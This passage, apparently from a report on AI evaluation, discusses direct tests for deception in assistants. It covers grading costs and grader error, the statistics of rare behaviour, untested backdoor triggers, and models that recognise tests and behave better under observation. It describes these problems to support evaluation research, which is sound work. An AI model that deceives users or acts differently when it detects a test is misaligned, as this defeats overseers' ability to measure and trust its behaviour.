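Direct tests measure a model's propensity instead of inferring it from the training text. They can also be run on the finished assistant, so the results include the effects of post-training. The deception developer could give the assistant tasks in which lying would help it succeed and measure how often it lies. Running the same tests on the base model and after each stage of post-training would show at which stage any change occurred, as Gadhia and colleagues did for gender.

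Tests usually cost much less than pretraining another model, but thorough ones need a lot of output and a reliable way to grade it. Thaler and colleagues generated more than three million responses, and Calderon and colleagues graded more than four million. Automated graders make mistakes. Gadhia and colleagues used one to identify a character's gender, and in stories where the prompt had specified the gender, the grader's label matched the prompt 90.5% of the time. Deception is harder to grade than gender because the grader may have to work out what information the model had.

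Rare behaviors need large tests. Suppose an assistant deceives nobody in 1,000 independent trials. With 95% confidence, its true rate of deception in that kind of situation is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, an assistant would deceive people about 3,000 times in a million similar conversations. The trials also provide little evidence about other situations, such as prompts containing a backdoor trigger that the testers don't know about.

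A more difficult problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. More trials of the same test won't help, because the model can recognize all of them. Testers can make the tasks more realistic or study records of real use, although deception that fools users may also fool the people reading the records. They can also change what the model believes about its situation, as Højmark and colleagues did by training o3 on documents about its grader. Filtering out documents about AI deception could make this problem worse or better, since some of them also explain how researchers test for it. Removing those might leave a model less able to recognize these tests, which would make the results easier to trust even if the model's propensity to deceive had not changed.
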